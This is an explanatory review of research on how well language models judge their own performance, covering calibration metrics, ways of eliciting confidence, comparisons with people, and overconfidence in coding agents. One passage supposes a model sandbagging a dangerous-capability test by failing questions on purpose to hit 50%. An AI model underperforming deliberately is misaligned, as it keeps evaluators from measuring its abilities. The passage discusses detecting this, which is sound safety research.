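# How well language models judge their own performance, and what they need in order to use feedback

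## What does it mean for a model to judge its own performance, and how is that measured?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People use these models to answer questions and, as agents, to carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. Self-assessment is a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, to succeed at a task, or to do well in a domain. The estimate matters because users and other programs use it to decide whether to accept an answer, pay for an attempt, or ask a person to check. Most studies up to early 2026 found that models overestimated their chances of success, although some later models underestimated them.

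*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a software engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in a login service. Before any code exists, the model puts the chance of success at 72%. Partway through, a second copy reviews the work so far and estimates 78%. A third copy reviews the finished patch, describes it as "a correct and complete fix" and estimates 92%. A fourth, instructed to look for bugs, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

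Suppose the test suite then returns a message naming the failed check, and the agent reads it, edits the code and runs the tests again. This involves three abilities. The agent can judge its own performance, as it did when it gave the estimates of 72% and 92%, revise that judgement after the failure, both about this patch and about its skill at such jobs, and correct the code. An agent may well have one of these abilities without the others. It could fix the bug and still estimate 92% on the next job, or lower its estimate to 30% and be unable to work out what to change.

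The 72% is in-advance confidence, the probability of success a model states before attempting a task. The 92% is after-the-fact confidence, which it states once it has answered or finished. To keep the two separate, Kaddour and colleagues let the in-advance agent read the code but not run or change anything. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, switched off hidden reasoning on short programming tasks, because a model that reasons at length before replying can solve the whole task before it reports its "in-advance" confidence.

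The "self" in self-assessment also needs a definition, since the copy that judged the patch did not write it. Kaddour and colleagues define the quantity as

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | information I)

where IS stands for "I succeed" and I may include the task description, a half-finished attempt or the final patch. The self here is the model, and any particular run of it is incidental.

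### External feedback and self-correction

The test message in the example is external feedback, which is information about a model's output that comes from outside the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also lists compiler diagnostics, tool responses and probes of a deployed program. In self-correction, the model has no such information and rereads its answer, criticises it and writes another. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known method of each kind. Self-Refine is a form of self-correction in which a model criticises and revises its current answer. Reflexion uses external feedback, and the model writes down lessons from the task's feedback and reads them on later trials.

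External feedback can give a model information it lacked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an agent that rewrites a parser believing that empty fields should disappear. The agent is unlikely to find the mistake by rereading the code with the same belief, but a failing test that requires an empty field to keep its place exposes it. The feedback may still be incomplete, because a failing test can show a symptom without identifying the cause.

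When a coding agent writes its own tests, the results are hard to classify as either external feedback or self-judgment. The tests run outside the model, but one misunderstanding can shape both the code and the tests, so the code can pass and still be wrong. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Among such stages that came right after a failed stage, 24.5% did.

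### Learning from the context, and learning by training

A model's weights are the numbers that training has set. Its context is the text it can read while producing its next output, including the record of earlier attempts. Write θ for the weights, x for the context and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the output. The model gives that output the probability

p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p_θ(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

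A failure message changes the model's input x but not its weights θ. The new input changes the probabilities the model assigns to its next edit and to the next confidence it states. If someone deletes the message and starts a new session, those probabilities return to what they were before.

In one experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They left the earlier offers, decisions, submissions and outcomes in the context. Anything the model had learned by the ninth contract came from reading that context.

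Written notes can carry a lesson from one session to another. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes a program for a robot putting a moka pot on a stove. After a failure, the agent changes the target to the pot's handle, runs the program again from fifty initial states, and adds a short note on the failure and its fix to a library for agents on other tasks. The model's weights don't change, so a later agent benefits only if the note enters its context and the agent acts on it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) therefore argues that only later tasks can show whether the agent has improved, since a passing test shows just that the current program works.

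Training changes the model's weights, θ, so its effects carry into every later conversation without anything being added to the context. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) make many copies of a model and add a little random noise to the weights of each. They ask every copy factual questions and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answers. A copy gets two points for a correct answer it said it knew, none for a wrong answer it said it knew, and one whenever it said it did not know, whether its answer was right or wrong. The next version of the model is an average of the copies, weighted towards those with high scores.

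### How researchers obtain a confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that measuring calibration requires only two things for each task: the model's confidence and a verdict on whether it succeeded. An answer key or test suite usually provides the verdict, but the confidence is less straightforward.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in its answers is to ask for it. The model can reply with a percentage or choose from a set of phrases. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, offered ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. *ANTE* (2026) has a coding agent predict whether a test will pass and add either "trust" or "abstain". Asking works with any model on almost any task, but the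 replies are coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the model Qwen3-32B for its confidence across a standard dataset of film-review sentences. Its replies took only eight different values, and more than half of the replies were exactly 95%. With so few values, there are few possible cut-offs for rejecting answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, but reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%.

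Token probabilities give a finer measure. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can use the probability the model gave to "B". For a longer output, a researcher can use the product above, but it shrinks with every added token, so researchers often take its T-th root to compare outputs of different lengths. The probability of a long text also depends on its wording as well as its content, so a correct answer with many equally good phrasings can score low. Researchers can also ask the model a yes-or-no question about the answer and use the probabilities of the two replies. Park and colleagues ask whether the model knows the answer and compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). All these methods need access to token probabilities, and Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Bedrock among the interfaces that do not return them.

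Repeated sampling needs no such access. It estimates correctness from output consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question. For example, the researcher asks the model a question ten times, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and if seven of the ten agree, the confidence is 0.7. This multiplies the compute needed by the number of samples. The method also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because ten identical wrong answers give a confidence of 1.

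A probe is a small statistical model that predicts success from a language model's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. It learns to do this from past tasks with known outcomes. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, took the last layer's activations at the end of each action by a coding agent, averaged them over the attempt, compressed the result to 64 dimensions and fitted a logistic regression. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B writing database queries, the probe scored a successful attempt above a failed one 84% of the time, compared with 62% for token probabilities. A probe requires access to the activations and labelled outcomes. Its output is a researcher's reading of the model rather than something the model has stated, so a probe can be good even when the model's stated confidence is useless.

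These four methods do not all measure the same thing. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped to predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for its token probabilities, though it was a poorer guide to whether the answer was right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traces the stated number to a signal that forms around the answer, which the model retrieves later and which token probabilities only partly explain. Studies also disagree about which method better separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, conclude from earlier studies that token probabilities do this better than stated confidence, but Merdjanovska and colleagues found the reverse with Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets. A finding that a model is overconfident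 therefore means little unless the reader knows how its confidence was measured.

### The measures

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match its observed success rates. A perfectly calibrated model solves 70% of the tasks to which it gives 70% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. For N tasks, let pᵢ be the model's confidence on task i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

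Overconfidence is the mean confidence minus the success rate. A negative value means underconfidence.

Overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the tasks into bins by confidence and makes the same comparison within each bin. It takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, then averages these differences, weighting each bin m by its number of tasks nₘ.

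ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |successₘ − confidenceₘ|

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome. Lower is better, as with ECE.

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidences. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn success has higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure. Ties count as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

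AUROC = P(p_success > p_failure) + ½ P(p_success = p_failure)

Suppose three models each attempt ten tasks and solve five. Model A's stated confidence is 80% on every task. Model B's is 90% on the five tasks it solves and 70% on the five it fails. Model C's is 50% on every task.

| Model | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
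| B | 90% on successes, 70% on failures | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 50% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A and B have the same mean confidence, 0.80, and the same success rate, 0.50, so they are equally overconfident. Yet every failure can be identified from B's confidence scores and none from A's. Overconfidence measures the direction and size of the average error, so opposite errors cancel. A model that gave 0% confidence on five tasks it solved and 100% on five it failed would have an overconfidence of zero.

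B looks worse than A when measured by ECE. All of A's tasks fall into one bin, with a gap of 0.30, so its ECE is 0.30. B's tasks fall into two bins. Every task in the 90% bin succeeds, a gap of 0.10, and every task in the 70% bin fails, a gap of 0.70, so B's ECE is the average, 0.40. These figures assume ten bins of equal width, as in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026). With two bins, all of B's tasks would fall into the same bin and its ECE would drop to 0.30, with no change in the model. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that ECE is most sensitive to the choice of bins in small samples, where many bins hold only a few tasks.

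C has a perfect ECE but cannot tell one task from another. Any model can achieve this by always stating its average success rate. Mammen and colleagues report a result close to this in real data for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small model that solved 22.5% of command-line tasks. Its fitted token probabilities had an ECE of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.482. Their Brier score was 0.175, and stating 22.5% every time would have given 0.174.

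The Brier score reflects B's advantage over A. A scores (5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.34, and B scores (5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.25. A forecaster minimises its expected Brier score by stating the true probability, which makes the score useful in training. However, the score combines calibration and discrimination into one number, so B and C both score 0.25, but for opposite reasons.

AUROC identifies B as the better judge, but it doesn't measure whether B's confidence is too high or too low. B would still score 1 if it said 2% on its successes and 1% on its failures. If a model has a high AUROC, its confidence may be correctable. A user who has noticed B's habit can read 90% as yes and 70% as no, and a fitted correction can do so automatically. But no relabelling can separate A's successes from its failures. A model can also get a good AUROC on a mixture of easy and hard tasks by recognising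 which ones would look hard to anybody, without any particular insight into itself. Estimates are also rough when there are few tasks. On 100 coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues estimated GPT-5.2-Codex's in-advance AUROC at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

Some studies ask only for a yes or a no, and there simple agreement misleads. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and always claims to know the answer will agree with its own results 90% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore use

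d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

d′ measures how well a model's claims to know an answer distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. It equals Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, the false-alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that it claimed to know, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero is chance performance. In tests of three models, Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results on 90.71% of questions, a higher share than for GPT 5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its d′ was the lowest, at 0.68 compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for the other two.

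### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call the wider ability metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and performance and acting on the results. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a framework that Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published in 1990, in which one level does the task and a second level monitors it. The second level receives information about performance (monitoring) and sends back adjustments (control). In the login example, the 92% is a product of monitoring, and running another test because the figure was low would be control. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also classes confidence calibration and noticing errors as monitoring, and correcting errors as control.

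"Metacognition" as used here does not imply consciousness. Kumaran and colleagues make claims only about function, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports the sceptical view that apparent metacognition is a by-product of imitating patterns in the training text. The measures above apply whether or not that view is right, because they only compare numbers with outcomes.

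A model can be able to judge whether its answers are right (monitoring) without acting on that judgment (control). Cacioli had 20 models answer questions and then choose to keep or withdraw each answer, and subtracted the withdrawal rate on correct answers from the rate on wrong ones. The difference was 39.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −1.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept about 97% of its answers. Cacioli reads Gemini's result as monitoring without control, but a model that keeps nearly all its answers may equally be unable to tell which ones are wrong.

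Cao and colleagues come closer to separating the two, because they also collected ratings. Across nine models, higher confidence before and after solving went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for more or less time when their confidence was low. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence of control in a different choice, whether to answer at all. Four models, including GPT-4o, tended to decline multiple-choice questions on which their confidence was low. In Gemma 3 27B, adding an artificial "high confidence" pattern to the activations made the model decline less often, and adding the opposite pattern made it decline more often. The two results are compatible, because Kumaran and colleagues offered the models the option of declining and urged caution, whereas Cao and colleagues, in their first test, did not tell the models to spend more effort where they were unsure.

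## How accurately do models judge their answers and general abilities?

### Confidence read from inside the model

An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion weights, nearly all trained only to continue text and not as chatbots. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the options closely matched how often those options were right, and larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the largest model chose it too rarely, and its accuracy and calibration both fell.

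Kadavath and colleagues then had the models judge their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, short programming tasks and a test of guessing the last word of a passage. After a model answers a question, a new prompt shows it the answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The probability it gives to "(A)", called P(True), measures its confidence in the answer. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. Showing the model five of its attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

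P(IK), short for "probability that I know", measures a model's confidence before it answers. The researchers sampled thirty answers to each trivia question, added an extra output to the model, and trained it to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. They tested the 52-billion-parameter model on other tasks, first after training it on trivia alone and then after training it on every task below except school mathematics.

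| Test | AUROC, trivia training | Brier, trivia training | AUROC, wider training | Brier, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model could already rank arithmetic questions well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Training on arithmetic raised the AUROC only a little and cut the Brier score by more than three-quarters. On the last-word test, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Some of the model's ability to distinguish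 what it knew from what it didn't therefore carried over to new tasks, but it mostly had to relearn calibration.

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check, they compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small, so general difficulty could account for much of the result. However, P(IK) rose when the context included a document relevant to the question or a useful hint for a mathematics problem.

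These results gave researchers reason to hope for honest systems, since a model needs some usable signal of its uncertainty to report it accurately. Steyvers and Peters count the study among the evidence that models can detect the limits of their knowledge. They say it disagrees with less favourable studies partly because some researchers ask a model to state its confidence and others infer it. Kadavath and colleagues inferred it, though they also tried training a model to state its confidence as a percentage. They saw no large gains in early experiments and continued with the extra output. They also briefly examined models trained further on human ratings to act as assistants. These models' probabilities were badly calibrated, but flattening them all by the same amount largely fixed the problem on three tests.

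### Stated confidence, in models and in people

Chatbots have often stated nearly the same high confidence whatever their answer. In 2025, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reported typical stated confidence from 90% for Llama 3.1-70b to 100% for GPT-3.5 on 2,487 questions like those in US medical exams. All the models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were more informative, exceeding 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

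*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, a study from the same year, measured models' confidence in their answers to a Chinese nursing exam. GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 67 of its 71 wrong answers (94%), Gemini 2.0 Pro to 30 of 32, and DeepSeek V3 to 33 of 35. GPT-4o also gave such scores to 99% of its right answers. The difference between 94% and 99% is statistically significant, but it would be of almost no help to someone deciding which answers to check.

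People are overconfident too, so it is useful to compare models with them. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues ran five such comparisons between November 2023 and March 2025 for *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025). In the first, 502 people and two chatbots predicted American football results. In the second, 106 people and two chatbots predicted Oscar winners. In the third, 164 people played a guessing game with hand-drawn sketches. In the fourth, 110 people answered trivia questions by saying whether a true figure was more or less than a given number. In the fifth, another 110 people answered questions about an unnamed university, such as which of two sports teams had the higher grades, so that nobody could look up the answers.

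Everyone gave a confidence for each answer and estimated how many they would get right in total. For the last three tasks, they estimated the total once after a short practice round that showed them the correct answers, and again after the main round, which did not.

| Task | Who | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
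| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
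| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Overall, the models judged their own performance about as well as people did, or slightly better. Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of the average gap between a participant's estimated and actual totals. The models' gap was smaller in 13, equal in 4 and larger in 7. In 28 comparisons of AUROC, the models were better in 10, equal in 14 and worse in 4. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in both groups, high confidence usually but not always accompanies right answers, and average confidence exceeds average accuracy.

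On some tasks, a model could match people without judging its answers well, because people's own confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. On the trivia questions, people's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, exactly chance, while Sonnet 3.5 reached 0.65 and Haiku 3.5 got 0.48. On the university questions, neither people nor models exceeded 0.58. Most participants scored close to the 15 out of 30 expected from guessing, so they had little knowledge for their confidence to track. The sketches were a fairer test of discrimination, and people scored 0.79 on them, ChatGPT 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. Gemini's figure is uncertain because it recognised so few sketches.

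The second estimates received the most attention. After the sketches, people's average error in estimating their total fell from 2.95 to 2.36, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67 and Gemini's from 9.10 to 13.47. Bittel wrote in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, that only the humans appeared able to adjust. The data are more mixed. People improved clearly on the sketches and marginally on the university questions, but they did not improve on the trivia, where their second estimates were lower than the score guessing would produce. Among the ten combinations of model and task, the error grew in six, shrank in three and did not change significantly in one. Haiku 3.5 improved both times it was tested, and Sonnet 3.5 improved on the trivia.

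Nobody saw the right answers in the main round, so the second estimate reflects what participants learned from the experience of answering. A person may notice that they hesitated over a sketch or drew a blank, but Cash and colleagues suggest that models lack such cues. Gemini's result in the practice round is harder to explain this way, because that round was closer to a test of external feedback. After seeing the correct answers to five practice sketches, Gemini predicted that it would recognise ten of the next twenty, but it recognised fewer than one.

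The estimates also varied much less than the scores. On the trivia, the four models predicted between 14.1 and 17.1 right answers and got between 9.8 and 16.2. Sonnet 3.5 scored highest and made the lowest prediction. Gemini predicted almost the same total as Sonnet, so Gemini was overconfident and Sonnet underconfident mainly because Sonnet got more answers right. As Cash and colleagues point out, a hundred conversations with one chatbot vary less than a hundred people do. The averages therefore describe these four models and are weak evidence about models in general.

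### Evidence from what models do

A model's stated confidence may have little to do with what it knows, since the model can produce a plausible number by imitating its training text. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead measured models' choices, a method taken from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence.

In the Delegate Game, a model and an invented teammate try to get as many questions right as they can together. The model first reads a record of fifty earlier questions showing whether the teammate got each one right. It then sees new questions one at a time and either answers or passes the question to the teammate. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate. Ackerman ran the game with 17 models released from early 2024 to August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.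 The multiple-choice and short-answer questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts. An earlier test had shown which questions each model could answer.

A model could do well at this game by passing on whatever would look hard to anybody. To allow for that, Ackerman used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once a third has been accounted for. With one control z, it is

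r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Let x be whether the model got the question right in the earlier test, y whether it chose to answer in the game, and z how easy the question looks. If x and y correlate at 0.4, and each correlates with z at 0.5, the partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2, so half of the apparent self-knowledge would come from recognising easy-looking questions. Ackerman controlled for several features at once, including subject, length and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty.

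Many models scored significantly above zero, and newer ones tended to score higher. But the highest score on any of the four question sets was 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation that the controls left unexplained. Few models showed the effect on all four sets.

This measure is demanding because a model can act sensibly on its uncertainty even when that uncertainty is a poor guide to the right answer. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman therefore ran a second analysis of the multiple-choice questions, replacing correctness with how widely the model had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test. The highest partial correlation rose to nearly 0.5, so at least some models' choices followed their own uncertainty.

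The models' decisions to pass a question to their teammate also tracked cues other than their own uncertainty. Ackerman asked the models what share of college-educated people would know each answer. Those guesses, combined with surface features of the question, often predicted the decision to pass at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Some of these cues misled the models. For example, several models were more likely to pass questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Some models were also reluctant to pass questions to a teammate, even to one with a perfect record, which may explain GPT-5's weak result.

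A model that used its self-knowledge well would raise the team's score above what either member could get alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 achieved such a gain on any question set: 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell what it would answer, which is different from knowing whether it would be right. The model sees a question from the earlier test with its previous answer blanked out. A message tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To be sure of doing so, it has to work out what it would have said. Since models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, Ackerman also ran a version in which the message said only that the first response had been lost. The score is

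lift = (change rate when told "wrong" − change rate when told "lost") / (1 − change rate when told "lost")

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% after the other message has a lift of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The best models changed their answers about half as much as they should have. Ackerman also checked whether the models might be guessing at random, picking an option they thought implausible, or becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 had results that none of these possibilities could explain on both multiple-choice sets. The models that did well on this test were often not the ones that did well at delegating, so predicting an answer and judging whether it is right may be separate abilities.

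Ackerman's study and the one by Cash and colleagues both found weak self-knowledge that varied between models. Liu and colleagues nevertheless place Ackerman among the researchers who find signs of metacognition in models, and Cash and colleagues among those who think models are still far from judging their confidence effectively.

*MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne) measured both confidence and behaviour in 12 frontier models, using seven tasks that were also given to 460 people. Most of the models produced usable confidence signals but failed to act on them appropriately. Wagers test whether a model acts on its confidence, because a bet at even odds, for example, is worth taking only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Only one of the 12 models combined good calibration with rational wagers.

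More accurate models didn't have better metacognition, and highly accurate ones routinely approved their own errors. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge than a weaker model's. People also failed to act on what they knew, but because of loss aversion, whereas the models were overconfident. People were clearly better than the models only at noticing when a question needed clarification. Petrova and colleagues' published summary of these results doesn't give scores for individual models, so the size of the gap between confidence and action is unclear.

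### General ability, and the direction of the error

Many of these figures describe models that have since been replaced, and findings about language models often weaken in newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimated that by the end of that period 44% of the effects had shrunk to a fifth of their original size or less, and another 34% had weakened. Studies differ on whether self-assessment is improving. Cash and colleagues saw no improvement over a year and a half, but they changed the task each time, so their chatbots are hard to compare across dates. Ackerman gave every model the same questions and found that newer ones did better at self-assessment.

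The newest evidence concerns general ability. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), posted on 5 December 2026, reports "quick experimental results" on the latest Claude and OpenAI models. Variengien first asked the models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally include this information. They could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or their tier, such as Haiku or Opus. A model with this limitation could not identify its own scores among published test results, even if it had access to them.

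Variengien also asked models to estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale for comparing models' abilities. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap tier and Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Cash and colleagues also found that models of very different ability made similar predictions on trivia. If models' estimates stay roughly the same while their abilities rise, overestimates will turn into underestimates.

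A model that underestimates itself on the index may still be right to doubt that it can do a job. Hong found that neither of the two leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

A model can place itself too low on Epoch's index of general ability and still state 95% confidence in a wrong answer, so Variengien's result doesn't mean that models have become underconfident about their answers. Most of the models in the earlier studies overestimated themselves, as did the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study. Sonnet 3.5 was already underconfident about trivia in early 2025, but its successor, Sonnet 3.7, overestimated its total score after answering the university questions.

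In a further test, Variengien gave the models access to the web and let them write and run code to find out what they could do. The models barely changed their estimates, and most of the changes they did make had little to do with how well they performed. They worked out when their knowledge ended and inferred that they must be a model released after that date.

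## Can models tell whether they will succeed at coding and agent tasks?

A model can misjudge more on a coding task than on a trivia question, because it has to predict its own later steps as well as judge what it knows. Hidden tests usually decide the outcome, so one overlooked requirement can make an otherwise good patch fail. Studies from late 2025 and early 2026 found that models were overconfident at nearly every stage of such work and poor at telling which attempts would fail.

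### Before the attempt

In a study reported in December 2025, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate, as a percentage, their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They told each model not to solve the problem and warned that failing it later would be "a very costly mistake". The model wrote the code in a separate conversation.

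Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, and AUROC appeared to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. However, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

The result also matters for safety testing. Suppose a model tried to hide its ability by scoring exactly 50% on a test of dangerous skills. It would have to choose which questions to get wrong. An overconfident model would fail some questions on purpose and others by accident, so it would score below 50%. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss the target by enough for testers to notice.

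*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun on newer models. It tested three models on jobs that an agent completes by typing commands in a terminal, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, and the researchers compared that estimate with its success rate over 32 attempts. One of the models, GLM-5.2, is an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, and the other two have about 9 billion each.

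| Model | Success, easier tasks | Overconfidence (points) | Success, harder tasks | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

All three models could tell that the harder tasks were harder, and lowered their estimates by almost as much as their success rates fell. They were much worse at allowing for their own ability. On the easier tasks, their average estimates ranged only from about 77% to 86%, while their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. On one web service authentication task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

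### From the first look to the finished patch

Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026) measured models' confidence at different stages of larger tasks. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the required change averages 107 lines across 4.1 files. As in the login example, separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The copies estimating partway through read the record of the attempt up to that point.

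Among the copies that reviewed finished patches, the average estimated success rate was 73% for GPT (true rate 35%), 77% for Gemini (true rate 22%) and 61% for Claude (true rate 27%). The table gives overconfidence in percentage points, with AUROC in brackets.

| Estimate made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +35 (0.62) | +77 (0.53) | +37 (0.64) |
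| 25% through | +32 (0.53) | +65 (0.49) | +31 (0.62) |
| 50% through | +28 (0.51) | +58 (0.64) | +10 (0.52) |
| 75% through | +12 (0.53) | +45 (0.64) | −10 (0.52) |
| After the work | +39 (0.58) | +55 (0.51) | +34 (0.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | +26 (0.55) | +40 (0.57) | +20 (0.64) |

Before starting a task, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

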